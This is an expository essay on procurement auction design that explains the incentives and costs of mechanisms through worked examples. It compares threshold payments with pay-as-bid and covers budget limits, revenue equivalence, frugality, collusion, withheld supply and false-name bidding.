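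Charalampopoulos and colleagues consider workers who arrive one at a time in random order and must accept or refuse a price immediately. The price is the value the worker would add multiplied by *B*/*T*, where *T* is a target for the total value. The buyer starts with the highest target, which gives the lowest prices, and keeps halving the target until the workers who accept have added enough value. The buyer then raises it again to avoid overpaying for long. The guaranteed factor is 1,046 for overlapping contributions, about 200 times better than before. This proves that a fixed guarantee is possible, but this one is too weak to be much use for predicting results in practice.

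All these factors apply to a buyer who places no value on unspent money. *From Welfare to Utility* (Eden, Goldner and colleagues, 2026) also studies a buyer who wants to maximise value minus payments. It shows that no rule can guarantee a fixed fraction of the best result if the buyer knows nothing about likely costs, even with a single worker. In that case the buyer can only name a price. If the job is worth 30 dollars and the price is 20, a worker with a reservation price of 25 refuses, and the buyer gains nothing instead of 5 dollars. If the price is 30, the buyer never gains anything. When the buyer knows the probability distributions of the costs, the paper's posted-price design guarantees a fifth of the best result.

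Anari and colleagues pointed out in 2014 that the proof behind the 2.41 limit needs only three workers, while online task markets may have thousands. They studied markets where each worker's reservation price is tiny compared with the budget. The proportional-share rule can still lose half the value in these markets. Suppose the buyer has 60 dollars, 60 workers would do the job for nothing, and another 60 want 1 dollar each. The 61st bid is 1 dollar, which is more than 60/61, so the buyer hires only the first 60 and pays them 1 dollar each. A buyer who knew the reservation prices could hire all 120.

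Anari and colleagues found a rule that guarantees 1 − 1/*e* (about 63 percent) of the best value in such markets, and proved that no rule that keeps bidding honest can guarantee more. Under their rule, the buyer hires the more expensive workers for only part of their time, so the rule must also set a payment for part of a job.

### When the bid decides how much work a worker gets

Suppose the five workers' reservation prices are hourly rates, and the buyer has two shifts to fill. The lowest bidder gets 10 hours and the second-lowest gets 8.

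Paying each worker the next-higher bid, by analogy with Vickrey's rule, can reward overbidding when shifts differ in length. If everyone bids honestly, A, who would work for 10 dollars an hour, works 10 hours at B's rate of 14 dollars and gains 40 dollars. If A instead bids 14.01, B takes the long shift, and A works 8 hours at C's rate of 16 dollars and gains 48. This also raises the workers' total cost from 212 to 220 dollars. Advertisers under the generalized second-price rule have the same reason to drop to a lower slot.

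The solution is to give each block of hours its own threshold. A gets at least 8 hours with any bid below 16 dollars, and the other 2 hours only with a bid below 14. So the buyer pays A 8 × 16 + 2 × 14 = 156 dollars. The work costs A 100 dollars, so A gains 56. If A bid 14.01, it would keep the 8 hours at 16 dollars but lose the other 2, which each bring a gain of 4 dollars. Its gain would fall to 48 dollars.

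B receives 16 dollars an hour for the short shift and makes a total gain of 16 dollars. If B undercut A, B would receive only A's rate of 10 dollars an hour for the 2 extra hours and lose 4 dollars on each.

A selection rule can divide work into any number of blocks. If *w*(*z*) is again the amount of work a worker gets by bidding *z*, adding up the thresholds of all the blocks gives Myerson's payment formula. It is the earlier formula for machine owners, in a version that pays nothing to a worker whose bid is too high to get any work:

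*p*(*b*) = *b* · *w*(*b*) + ∫ from *b* to ∞ of *w*(*z*) d*z*

The first term covers an honest worker's cost, and the integral is the worker's gain. On a graph of work against bid, the gain is the area under the curve to the right of the worker's bid. For A, the first term is 10 × 10 = 100. A would get 10 hours of work at bids from 10 to 14 dollars and 8 hours at bids from 14 to 16 dollars, so the area is 10 × 4 + 8 × 2 = 56, as before. For a single job, the formula gives the ordinary threshold payment.

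The gain has to be this area because workers can copy each other's bids. Take two possible reservation prices, *b* and a higher one *b*′, and write *g*(*b*) and *g*(*b*′) for the gains from honest bidding. A worker with the lower price *b* can bid *b*′ and do the same work as the other worker at a lower cost, so *g*(*b*) has to be at least *g*(*b*′) + (*b*′ − *b*) · *w*(*b*′). In the other direction, a worker with the higher price can bid *b*, so *g*(*b*′) has to be at least *g*(*b*) − (*b*′ − *b*) · *w*(*b*). Together, the two conditions give:

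(*b*′ − *b*) · *w*(*b*′) ≤ *g*(*b*) − *g*(*b*′) ≤ (*b*′ − *b*) · *w*(*b*)

So *w*(*b*′) can't be larger than *w*(*b*), which means a higher bid never brings more work. When the two prices are very close, the two ends are usually almost equal, and the gain grows by *w*(*b*) for each dollar the price falls. If we start from a price so high that the worker gets no work and no gain, these small increases add up to the area.

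The area also has to be finite. Amanatidis, Klumper and colleagues (2023) include this condition in their version of the theorem in *Partial Allocations in Budget-Feasible Mechanism Design*. If a buyer promised everyone at least one hour of work however high their bids, the area would be infinite and no payment would be large enough.

The formula also explains how Anari and colleagues do better than the proportional-share rule. The buyer buys a fraction ln(*e* − *c*/*r*) of the job from a worker who wants *c* dollars for all of it. The fraction is 1 when *c* is zero and falls to zero when *c* reaches about 1.72*r*. The buyer starts with a large *r* and lowers it until the payments fit the budget. The buyer calculates *r* separately for each worker, as if that worker had bid zero, so that workers can't influence their own *r*.

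With 60 free workers, 60 one-dollar workers and a budget of 60 dollars, *r* is about 0.71. Each free worker does a whole job for about 71 cents, and each one-dollar worker does about 26 percent of a job for about 29 cents. The buyer gets the equivalent of about 76 jobs instead of 60, which is 63 percent of the possible 120.

Buying part of a job also helps in small markets. Amanatidis and colleagues give a rule that achieves a factor of 2 without a lottery when the buyer can divide the work freely and values it in proportion to the amount. No rule without a lottery can get below 2.41 when jobs must be bought whole. They assume that the buyer could afford any one worker in full. When each worker offers several levels of service, and each further level adds no more value than the one before, their factor is 3.73.

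### Sharing work on purpose

Some buyers divide the work among several suppliers to avoid depending on one. In a blockchain network, a dominant supplier could raise its prices, or its failure could stop the service. Garimidi and colleagues therefore propose giving each supplier a share of the work proportional to 1/*b*^α, where *b* is the supplier's bid per unit of work. The shares are nearly equal when α is close to zero, and almost all the work goes to the lowest bidder when α is very large.

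Take two suppliers and α = 2, and suppose the other supplier bids 1. A supplier who bids *b* then gets a share of 1/(1 + *b*²), and Myerson's formula gives the payment:

*p*(*b*) = *b*/(1 + *b*²) + ∫ from *b* to ∞ of 1/(1 + *z*²) d*z*

If both suppliers bid 1, each does half the work and receives 1/2 + π/4, or about 1.285. A supplier with a cost of 1 per unit spends 1/2 on the work and gains about 0.785. The table shows what this supplier would get from other bids.

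| Bid | Share of the work | Payment | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.507 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.285 | 0.785 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.864 | 0.664 |

The buyer pays the two suppliers 2.57 in total for work that costs them 1. If one supplier did everything at the second-lowest bid, the buyer would pay only 1. Sharing is expensive because even a supplier with a very high bid keeps some of the work, so the curve has a long tail that adds to the area under it. With α at 1 or below, that area is infinite and no finite payment makes honest bidding optimal.

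A maximum bid lowers the payments by cutting off the tail. If the buyer gives no work to anyone who bids above 2, each supplier receives about 0.82 instead of 1.285, and the total payment drops to 1.64.

Sharing also gives work to less efficient suppliers. Garimidi and colleagues prove that with *n* suppliers and α of at least 1, the total cost of the work is at most 1 + (*n*/α)^(1/α) times the cost of having the cheapest supplier do all of it. With two suppliers and α = 2, this bound is twice the minimum cost, but the work actually costs at most about 21 percent more than the minimum. That worst case occurs when one supplier's cost is about 2.4 times the other's. If the gap is larger, the expensive supplier gets so little work that the extra cost shrinks again.

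The payment is also hard to explain and compute. Suppliers would have to understand why a payment based on the area under a curve makes honest bidding their best choice, and the network would have to approximate the payment numerically. For these reasons, and because a supplier could gain by bidding under several names, Garimidi and colleagues also study simpler payments that don't make honest bidding the best choice. One of them keeps the same shares but pays each supplier their own bid for every unit of work.

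## What do workers bid when they are paid their own bid, and does the buyer save money?

Pay-as-bid is the most common format for public tenders, according to Palazzotto and Cristi, and public procurement averaged 12.9 percent of GDP across OECD countries in 2021. Workers who are paid their own bids gain nothing from bidding honestly, so they will bid more. Any saving compared with paying A, B and C 18 dollars each depends on how much the workers raise their bids.

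### The equilibrium bid

Suppose *n* workers compete for one job. Each believes that the rivals' costs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A price of 1 could stand for 100 dollars, and the buyer rejects any bid above 1.

We look for a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which all workers use the same strategy *s*, and a higher cost leads to a higher bid. If a worker with cost *c* imitates cost *z*, the bid *s*(*z*) wins when all *n* − 1 rivals have costs above *z*, which has probability (1 − *z*)ⁿ⁻¹. The average gain is therefore

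(*s*(*z*) − *c*) · (1 − *z*)ⁿ⁻¹

Imitating a slightly higher cost brings more money for a win but makes a win less likely. In equilibrium these two effects must cancel out at *z* = *c*, or the worker would want to imitate someone else. Setting the derivative to zero there gives

*s*′(*c*) · (1 − *c*) = (*n* − 1) · (*s*(*c*) − *c*)

The solution is

*s*(*c*) = *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*

Its slope is (*n* − 1)/*n*, so both sides of the condition equal (*n* − 1)(1 − *c*)/*n*.

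With four workers, a worker with a cost of 0.2 bids 0.4. The table shows what this worker would earn by imitating other costs.

| Cost imitated | Bid | Chance of winning | Gain from a win | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 0.325 | 0.729 | 0.125 | 0.091 |
| 0.2 (own cost) | 0.40 | 0.512 | 0.20 | 0.102 |
| 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.343 | 0.275 | 0.094 |
| 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.216 | 0.35 | 0.076 |

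The same pattern holds for every cost. With the formula for *s* substituted in, the average gain has slope −(*n* − 1)(*z* − *c*)(1 − *z*)ⁿ⁻², which is positive when *z* is below *c* and negative when *z* is above it. Bidding under 0.25 doesn't help, since a bid of 0.25 is already certain to win.

When workers are paid their own bids, each one bids the threshold payment they would expect to receive if they won. If a worker with cost *c* has the lowest cost among *n* workers, the rivals' costs are uniformly distributed between *c* and 1, and the lowest of them averages *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*. With more workers, the next-lowest cost is closer to *c*, so the mark-up is smaller.

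The condition has other solutions, which add *K*/(1 − *c*)ⁿ⁻¹ to every bid for some positive number *K*. These bids grow without limit as *c* approaches 1, so the rule against bids above 1 excludes them.

### Why both rules cost the same on average

The lowest of *n* costs spread evenly between 0 and 1 averages 1/(*n* + 1), and the second-lowest averages 2/(*n* + 1). Under threshold payments, the buyer pays the second-lowest cost. Under pay-as-bid, the average payment is

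1/(*n* + 1) + (1 − 1/(*n* + 1))/*n* = 2/(*n* + 1)

With four workers, the buyer pays 0.4 on average under either rule.

This is an example of *revenue equivalence*. The name comes from selling auctions, where the payments are the seller's revenue. The reason is the imitation argument that gave Myerson's payment formula, applied to each worker's average chance of winning. If *q*(*t*) is the chance that a worker with cost *t* gets the job, then in equilibrium

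average gain at cost *c* = average gain at cost 1 + ∫ from *c* to 1 of *q*(*t*) d*t*

Elkind, Sahai and Steiglitz prove a procurement version of this formula in *Frugality in Path Auctions*. For the worker with a cost of 0.2, the integral is 0.8⁴/4 = 0.1024, the same average gain as in the table. The formula doesn't include the payment rule. So if two auctions give each worker the same chance of winning as the other does, and give the highest-cost worker the same gain, then every worker is equally well off on average in either auction and the buyer pays the same on average.

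The formula also holds only if workers' costs are independent and can take any value in a range, and if workers care only about their average gain. Workers who dislike risk would bid lower under pay-as-bid to improve their chance of getting the job, and the buyer would save money.

The unlimited bids violate the condition on the highest-cost worker. With four workers and *K* = 0.1, every worker gains 0.1 more on average, whatever their cost, and the buyer's average payment doubles from 0.4 to 0.8.

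Equivalence doesn't hold for each set of workers. Suppose the five workers compete for three jobs and believe that reservation prices lie evenly between 0 and 50 dollars. Each again bids the threshold payment they would expect on winning:

| Worker | Reservation price | Pay-as-bid equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 30.63 |
| B | 14 | 31.47 |
| C | 16 | 32.02 |
| D | 18 | 32.65 |
| E | 40 | 43.59 |

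The buyer pays A, B and C a total of 94.12 dollars under pay-as-bid, instead of 54 under threshold payments, because D's reservation price is lower than they expected. If D's and E's reservation prices were both 45 dollars, threshold payments would cost 135 dollars, while pay-as-bid would still cost 94.12. Over all possible sets of five workers, both rules cost an average of 100 dollars. So pay-as-bid doesn't save money on average here, but its payments vary less, which may suit a buyer who has to plan spending.

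### Letting the buyer add the mark-up

The buyer could spare workers the calculation by asking for their costs, turning each reported cost *c* into a bid of *c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*, and running the pay-as-bid auction with those bids. A worker with a cost of 0.2 who reports 0.4 gets a bid of 0.55 and gains 0.076 on average, as before. By reporting honestly, the worker gains 0.102. Honest reporting is therefore a Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

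The same trick works for any auction that has an equilibrium, because the buyer can carry out each worker's strategy for them. Elkind and colleagues use this result, called the *revelation principle*, to limit their search for the cheapest auction to those in which honest bidding is an equilibrium.

The principle makes honest reporting an equilibrium, but not a dominant strategy. Suppose the three rivals all report 0.9. The worker with a cost of 0.2 gains 0.2 by reporting honestly, but would gain 0.7175 by reporting 0.89, which gives a bid of 0.9175 and still wins.

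Honest reporting also depends on the buyer adding the right mark-up for the number of workers. Suppose the buyer adds the mark-up for four workers, but only two turn up and both know it. If the rival is honest, a worker with a cost of 0.2 does best to report about 0.47, which raises the worker's average gain from 0.16 to 0.21. With threshold payments, the buyer doesn't need to adjust for the number of workers, because honest bidding is best whether two turn up or four.

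### The buyer's best cap

If the payment rule makes no difference to the average cost, a buyer who wants to spend less has to change who gets the job. The simplest way is to lower the cap, which means sometimes hiring nobody.

Suppose the job is worth 1 to the buyer. A worker with cost *c* receives *c* · *q*(*c*) on average to cover the work, plus a gain equal to the integral of *q*(*t*) from *c* to 1. When we average this gain over all costs between 0 and 1, each *q*(*t*) counts once for every *c* below *t*, so its total weight is *t*. The gain therefore adds as much to the average payment as the work itself:

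average payment to a worker = ∫ from 0 to 1 of 2*c* · *q*(*c*) d*c*

The buyer pays as if each worker's cost *c* were 2*c*. It should hire the cheapest worker only if 2*c* is below 1, so the best cap is 1/2 for any number of workers.

For costs that aren't evenly spread, Elkind and colleagues replace 2*c* with the *virtual cost*, *c* + *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*), where *F*(*c*) is the probability of a cost below *c* and *f*(*c*) is the density at *c*. The second term is included because hiring a worker with cost *c* means paying more to every worker with a lower cost. Brown University's *Myerson’s Optimal Auction Design* (2025) proves the matching result for selling auctions. The method requires the virtual cost to rise with the actual cost, since otherwise selecting by virtual cost might not be monotone.

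The cap helps the buyer most when there are few workers. It raises the buyer's average profit (the job's value minus the payment) from 0 to 0.25 with one worker, from 0.333 to 0.417 with two, and from 0.6 to 0.6125 with four. A buyer with two workers would gain more from finding a third than from setting the best cap, since the average profit with three workers and no cap is 0.5.

With four workers, the buyer also goes without the job one time in 16, even though at least one worker would have done it for less than it is worth to the buyer. A buyer who must have the work done can't use this cap.

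The same cap is best under both payment rules. Under pay-as-bid, the cap lowers the bid of a worker with a cost of 0.2 from 0.40 to about 0.37.

### What happens when bids have no limit

Suppose A and E compete for a single pay-as-bid job, know each other's reservation prices of 10 and 40 dollars respectively, and may bid any amount. In the unlimited equilibria that Palazzotto and Cristi construct, both bid randomly above some high starting point. If that point is 1,000 dollars, E's bid is above *b* with probability 990/(*b* − 10), and A's is above *b* with probability 960/(*b* − 40).

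If A bids 1,000 dollars, A wins for certain and gains 990. If A bids 2,000, A gains 1,990 with probability 990/1,990, which also averages 990. Every bid of 1,000 or more gives A this same average gain, and any lower bid gives less. The same is true for E, whose average gain is 960.

At these prices the 30-dollar difference in cost hardly matters, so A and E are almost equally likely to win. The work costs about 25 dollars on average, although A could always do it for 10. The waste grows without limit as E's reservation price rises.

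Economists measure this kind of loss by the *price of anarchy*. In procurement, it is the average cost of the work in the worst equilibrium divided by the average cost if the cheapest supplier always did it. Write *R* for the highest possible cost divided by the lowest. Palazzotto and Cristi find these worst cases for pay-as-bid:

| Bids the buyer accepts | Price of anarchy | If *R* = 10 | If *R* = 100 |
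|---|---|---|---|
| Any | *R* | 10 | 100 |
| Up to the highest possible cost | 1 + (*R* − 1)/*e*² | 2.2 | 14.4 |
| Up to the best single cap | about √*R*/*e* + 0.43 | 1.7 | 4.1 |

The second row comes from converting the auction into a selling auction, as before, and applying a result by Jin and Lu. They proved that the winner's value in a first-price selling auction averages at least 1 − 1/*e*² (about 86 percent) of the highest value.

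In the last row, the buyer rejects all bids above the cap and has the work done elsewhere at the highest possible cost. A low cap makes it harder for expensive suppliers to win, but it also rejects more suppliers who would have been cheaper than the alternative. If costs range from 1 to 100, the best cap is about 24. Secret or random caps can't do much better. Under a mild condition, any such cap chosen using only the range of costs has a price of anarchy of at least √*R*/8.

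Governments already use such limits. European rules let authorities reject tenders above a budget set beforehand. Japan's national government keeps the maximum price for its construction auctions secret, and if every bid exceeds it, the suppliers bid again.

These figures are worst cases over all equilibria. In the example with evenly spread costs and the equilibrium bids above, the cheapest worker always wins, so there is no efficiency loss. Garimidi and colleagues also find moderate losses when suppliers share the work, know each other's costs and receive their own bid per unit. With 16 suppliers, none more than twice as expensive as the cheapest, and α = 4 in their sharing rule, the work costs at most 40 percent more than the minimum.

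### Pay-as-bid under a budget

A fixed budget caps the buyer's spending, but under pay-as-bid the buyer may still get little for the money. *Equilibria and Learning in Modular Marketplaces* (Bhawalkar, Dean and colleagues, 2025) studies a platform that buys computing services from sellers who set their own prices. Suppose the buyer has 60 dollars and always picks the most valuable team it can afford. Ten workers would work for nothing, and one of them is worth slightly more than the others. In one equilibrium, all ten bid 60 dollars, so the buyer can afford only one worker and picks the best. If another worker bids 30 instead, the buyer still can't afford both and keeps the best one.

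The buyer can avoid this by ranking workers by value per dollar and hiring down the list until the next worker would exceed the budget. Under this rule, a worker who bids less moves up the list. In the running example, it is an equilibrium, to within a few cents, for A, B and C to bid just under 18 dollars while D and E bid honestly. The buyer spends almost 54 dollars, about what it would spend with threshold payments.

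Bhawalkar and colleagues prove that under this rule every equilibrium gives the buyer at least (1 − λ)²/(2 − λ) of the value it could get if it knew all costs, where λ is the largest cost as a share of the budget. This guarantee is about 43 percent when λ is 0.1, and it approaches 50 percent as λ shrinks toward zero. Threshold payments can do at least as well in such markets, since the rule Anari and colleagues designed for divisible jobs guarantees 63 percent.

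The result assumes that sellers know each other's costs. Bhawalkar and colleagues show that sellers can also reach an equilibrium by trial and error if the same purchase repeats many times. But after each round the platform has to tell each seller the highest price at which that seller would have been selected, so the platform still has to compute thresholds.

In *Compensation Design* (Anagnostides, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2026), workers decide whether to take part instead of submitting bids. The buyer pays each participant a share of the budget equal to the value that would be lost without them divided by the total value. If the jobs are identical and the budget is 60 dollars, three participants receive 20 dollars each and four would receive 15. If A, B and C take part, D stays out because 15 dollars doesn't cover D's cost of 18. It is also an equilibrium for A, B and D to take part while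 C stays out.

In the worst equilibrium, the buyer gets at least (1 − λ)/(2 − λ) of the best possible value, which again approaches half as λ approaches 0. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that no payment rule that ignores costs and avoids lotteries can guarantee more than half. So a buyer who gives up the bids loses little in the worst case compared with pay-as-bid.

### When winners are hard to replace

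In all these examples, the buyer can replace one worker with another. Threshold payments become expensive when it can't.

Suppose ten couriers can carry a parcel across the country in a relay for 4 dollars each, or 40 in total, and a single driver can take it the whole way for 50. The buyer chooses the relay because it is cheaper. Any one courier could have asked for 10 dollars more without losing the job, so each has a threshold of 14. Paying these thresholds costs the buyer 140 dollars, although the driver would have done the job for 50.

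In *Frugal path mechanisms* (2002), Archer and Tardos showed that the total payment can be many times the actual cost even when another route is almost as cheap. *Frugal Mechanism Design via Spectral Techniques* (2009) has a simpler case, in which a route of free links competes with a single link that costs 1. The buyer pays 1 for every link on the free route.

A different selection rule can't remove the problem. Elkind and colleagues prove this for every rule that makes honest bidding a dominant strategy, pays losers nothing and never makes an honest worker lose money. Their argument works as follows for two relays of ten couriers, each courier with a cost of 4 dollars:

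1. Pick one courier from each relay and raise both their bids by 10 dollars. There are 100 such pairs, and for each pair the rule has to choose a relay.
2. The losing relay always contains one of the 20 couriers. With 100 losses among 20 couriers, at least one courier, say on the second relay, must be in the losing relay five times or more.
3. So when that courier bids 14, the first relay wins even if any one of five of its own couriers also bids 14.
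4. If everyone on the first relay now bids 4, the relay still wins, and those five couriers have thresholds of at least 14.

The buyer then pays at least 5 × 14 + 5 × 4 = 90 dollars for work that costs 40, while the other relay would cost 50.

Under pay-as-bid, the ten couriers could raise their bids only until the total reached the driver's 50 dollars. Immorlica, Karger and colleagues, in *First-Price Procurement Auctions*, show that if the buyer settles ties by a fixed rule, a pay-as-bid auction always has an equilibrium in which no group of workers can all gain by changing their bids together.

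That is a strong requirement, and without it pay-as-bid can also be expensive. Suppose one worker can do a job for 1 dollar, two others can do it together for 2 dollars each, and a fourth can do it alone for 6. It is an equilibrium, to within a cent, for the first worker to bid just under 6 and everyone else to bid 6. Neither member of the pair can win by lowering only their own bid, because their partner's bid is already 6, but they could win together by each bidding just under 3.

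The *frugality ratio* in Karlin, Kempe and Tamir's *Beyond VCG* divides the buyer's threshold payments by roughly the least that a pay-as-bid buyer would pay in equilibrium if workers knew each other's costs. In the running example, A, B and C would each bid up to D's 18 dollars, for a total of 54 dollars. Threshold payments also total 54 dollars, so the ratio is 1.

They prove that the ratio never exceeds 1 if and only if the possible teams form a *matroid* and no worker is indispensable. In a matroid, the buyer can pair up the members that any two possible teams don't share, so that replacing any one member of the first team with their counterpart still gives a possible team. The teams form a matroid when any three of five workers can do the job, but not in the courier example, because the driver can't stand in for just one leg of the relay.

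For routes, the ratio can grow in proportion to the number of links. Karlin and colleagues designed another monotone selection rule that keeps the ratio within a constant factor of the lowest possible for any given network. Singer proved that when the buyer has a hard budget and every possible team has at least two members, no rule that keeps bidding honest can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best result.

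Worst cases may be a poor guide to ordinary networks. In *On the Expected VCG Overpayment in Large Networks*, Karger and Nikolova study large random networks in which each pair of points has a direct link with probability *p* and every link costs 1. If a direct link exists, the buyer pays 2 for it, because the next-best route has two links. Otherwise, many two-link routes compete and the buyer pays no premium. The average premium is *p* and the average cost is 2 − *p*, so the buyer overpays by a fraction *p*/(2 − *p*) of the cost, or a third when *p* is one half.

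A buyer who knows the distribution of costs can also limit the overpayment. Suppose two relays have 100 couriers each, with costs spread evenly between 0 and 1. Uncapped threshold payments exceed each winning courier's cost by about 3.3 on average, although no courier's cost is above 1. Elkind and colleagues show that the best auction in this case also chooses the cheaper relay and pays thresholds, but caps each payment at 1.

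That auction costs the buyer the least on average among all auctions, including pay-as-bid, that have a Bayes-Nash equilibrium in which no worker expects to lose money. This also holds for other distributions if the buyer selects by virtual cost and virtual cost rises with actual cost. So pay-as-bid can be cheaper on average than a badly chosen threshold auction, but it can't be cheaper than the best one.

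### Choosing between them

The strongest reason to use pay-as-bid is its simplicity. Garimidi and colleagues stress that a supplier who bids at least their cost can't lose money, whatever the others do, and can easily check the payment. Sellers in a large marketplace can post prices without waiting for a platform to compute thresholds. Pay-as-bid may also be better when the buyer is hiring a relay or another team whose members are hard to replace and knows too little about costs to set sensible caps.

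When the buyer can easily replace one worker with another, threshold and pay-as-bid payments are the same on average, so on the theory alone, threshold payments look better to me only if we count mistakes. The pay-as-bid equilibrium assumes that workers agree about how many rivals they have and what those rivals' costs might be. If a worker with a cost of 0.2 expects one rival and bids 0.6, while a worker with a cost of 0.4 expects three and bids 0.55, the more expensive worker gets the job. Under threshold payments, both would bid their true costs and the cheaper worker would win.

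*Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets* (2025) compares pay-as-bid, threshold payments and a common price for all accepted suppliers, and proves that no payment rule strictly dominates any of the three. Its proof uses two suppliers who can each produce a unit of electricity at zero cost. In this example, every payment rule has an equilibrium in which the buyer still pays a positive price.

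## Which assumptions does the guarantee need?

With threshold payments, honest bidding is the best strategy for a worker who acts alone, offers one unit of work under one name, knows what the job costs and trusts the buyer to compute the price. If one of these conditions fails, a worker or the buyer may gain by cheating, and the buyer usually has to give up money or information to prevent it.

### Collusion

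The proof changes one worker's bid at a time, so it doesn't rule out profitable agreements between workers. Suppose D agrees with A, B and C to bid 41 dollars instead of 18. The lowest rejected bid is then E's 40, so A, B and C receive 40 dollars each, or 66 dollars more in total. D would not have been hired at 18 either, so D loses nothing. If the four split the extra money equally, each gains 16.50 dollars, while the buyer pays 120 instead of 54.

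D has no reason to break the agreement, since D's threshold is still 16 when the others bid honestly and the job costs D 18. A pay-as-bid ring is less stable, because A, B and C would have to bid just under 40 to get the money, and D could then profit by bidding 39.

Goldberg and Hartline (2004), in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*, proved that the only auctions in which two bidders who can pay each other gain nothing by colluding are those that offer each bidder a price fixed before the bids come in.

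The reason is that a small lie costs almost nothing. Suppose A's price rises as D's bid goes from 18 to 41 dollars, and divide that range into 1,000 steps of 2.3 cents. A worker in D's position whose reservation price is at the bottom of a step could bid the top of it instead. This changes whether the worker gets a job in at most one step, where it costs the worker at most 2.3 cents. In every other step the lie costs nothing, so the pair would collude if A's price rose there. A's price can therefore rise by at most 2.3 cents over the whole range. This limit shrinks to zero as the steps get smaller, so A's price can't depend on D's bid at all.

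The remedy is therefore a posted price, and the buyer must again guess what the workers will accept. Goldberg and Hartline studied a seller with unlimited copies of an item who knows only that buyers' values lie between 1 and *h*. They showed that no posted price, even a random one, can guarantee this seller more than 1/ln *h* of the profit from the best single price. If *h* is 100, that is about 22 percent. They also designed auctions that use a rough, randomised summary of all the bids, which a small ring is unlikely to change. These auctions need many bidders, because with only five workers, one bid can change any useful summary.

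In *Collusion-proof mechanisms for multi-unit procurement*, Hagen (2023) studied suppliers who can each deliver several units at rising cost. If colluders can exchange both money and units, the buyer has to offer everyone the same fixed price per unit. With unequal prices, a supplier offered a higher price could take on extra units and pay a supplier offered a lower price to produce them. The buyer may end up with no units.

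More rules resist collusion if the colluders can't pay each other. Under one of Hagen's rules, the buyer fixes as many prices as there are suppliers, say 14, 16, 17, 17 and 20 dollars, and offers the highest first. At 20 dollars, E leaves. With four suppliers left, the buyer offers the fourth-lowest price, 17, and D leaves. With three left, the third-lowest price is also 17, and A, B and C take the jobs. To bring the price back to 20, D and E would both have to stay, and E would have to do a job that costs it 40 dollars for 20. In the threshold auction, D could help the others without losing money.

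This rule doesn't control how many workers the buyer gets. Hagen also shows that every rule of this kind sometimes gives the work to the wrong suppliers. If suppliers' costs come independently from the same distribution, the buyer's best choice is to set all the prices equal, which amounts to a posted price.

A ring can even exploit a posted price if the jobs are scarce, as *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) shows for selling auctions. Suppose the buyer offers 20 dollars and draws lots among everyone who accepts, and A, B, C and D each have a 75 percent chance of a job. If E also enters, intending to pass any job to A, then A's chance rises to 90 percent at the others' expense. In *Posted Price and a Knockout Auction*, Wu (2025) finds that a seller with one item who wants the best worst-case revenue when bidders may collude should post a price and then run the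 "knockout" auction that a ring would hold among its members to decide who gets the item.

Another approach is to ask firms to report their partners. *Is Collusion-Proof Procurement Expensive?* (2015) applies a variant of Vickrey's auction that does this. In the five-worker example, a buyer who knew that A and D were partners could compute A's price from the bids of B, C and E alone. A would receive 40 dollars, B and C would still receive 18 each, and the total would be 76. A and D would have no reason to lie, because the buyer would already be paying them as much as they could get by lying. The paper estimates that such an auction would have raised California's highway construction costs by 34 to 107 million dollars, or 1.6 to 5 percent, depending on whether the ring had 4 or 15 members, so it is worthwhile only if collusion costs the state more than that.

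### Withheld supply

Suppose one company employs both A and C and bids for them separately. If it bids honestly, it receives 18 dollars for each and gains 8 + 2 = 10 dollars. If it keeps C out of the auction, the buyer hires A, B and D, and the lowest rejected bid is E's 40 dollars. The company then gains 30 dollars on A alone. The buyer pays 120 dollars, and D does work at a cost of 18 dollars that C would have done for 16.

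The company's second bid can set the price for its first job, so its own bids affect what it receives. Vickrey's original payment, which prices each unit separately for each seller, avoids this. Without the company, the buyer would have to hire B, D and E, whose work costs 72 dollars. With it, the buyer hires only B from outside, at a cost of 14 dollars. The company receives the difference, 58 dollars for two jobs, and makes a profit of 32 dollars. If it withheld C, it would receive 40 dollars for A's job and make only 30 dollars, so it offers both workers.

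The buyer pays 76 dollars in total. B gets 18 dollars for one job, and the company gets 58 dollars for two, an average of 29 dollars a job for the same work. The rule also gives bidders a reason to merge, because A and C would together receive only 36 dollars as separate bidders.

### False names

In the ordinary threshold auction, a worker who can do only one job gains nothing by bidding under several names, because an extra bid can only lower the lowest rejected bid or leave it unchanged. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (2023) makes the same point about second-price auctions for one item. A *Sybil* is a false identity that one participant controls, and an auction is Sybil-proof if nobody gains by using one.

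The work-sharing rule of Garimidi and colleagues doesn't have this protection. In the earlier example, with two suppliers, a cost of 1 each and α = 2, each supplier gains about 0.785 by bidding honestly. If one of them enters under two names and bids 1 under each, the buyer sees three suppliers and gives each name a third of the work. The gain per name falls to 0.435, but that supplier's total gain rises to 0.870.

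| Names used by one supplier | That supplier's share of the work | Its gain | The rival's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.870 | 0.435 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.969 | 0.097 |

A supplier that bids under ten names does 91 percent of the work, even though the rule was meant to avoid depending on a single supplier. If both suppliers use two names, each gains only about 0.605, less than if neither had cheated. A government can check who its bidders are, but this is often impossible on a blockchain that anyone may join.

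For such networks, Garimidi and colleagues propose a *Tullock contest*, a kind of competition in which everyone pays for a chance at a prize. The buyer sets a budget *B*. Each supplier names an amount *b*, receives a share of both the work and the budget in proportion to *b*, and pays *b* to the buyer. A supplier with cost *c* therefore gains

share × (*B* − *c*) − *b*

A supplier who splits *b* between two names gets the same total share and pays the same total amount, so false names bring nothing.

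Suppose the budget is 2 and there are two suppliers, each with a cost of 1. In equilibrium, each names 0.25, does half the work, receives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and gains 0.25. The buyer spends 1.50, compared with 2.57 under the honest version of the sharing rule.

But *b* is no longer a statement of cost, and the best *b* depends on what the rival does, so honest bidding disappears. A supplier can also lose money. If one names 0.25 and the other unexpectedly names 2, the first gets a ninth of the work and loses about 0.14. Garimidi and colleagues analyse the contest only for suppliers who know each other's costs.

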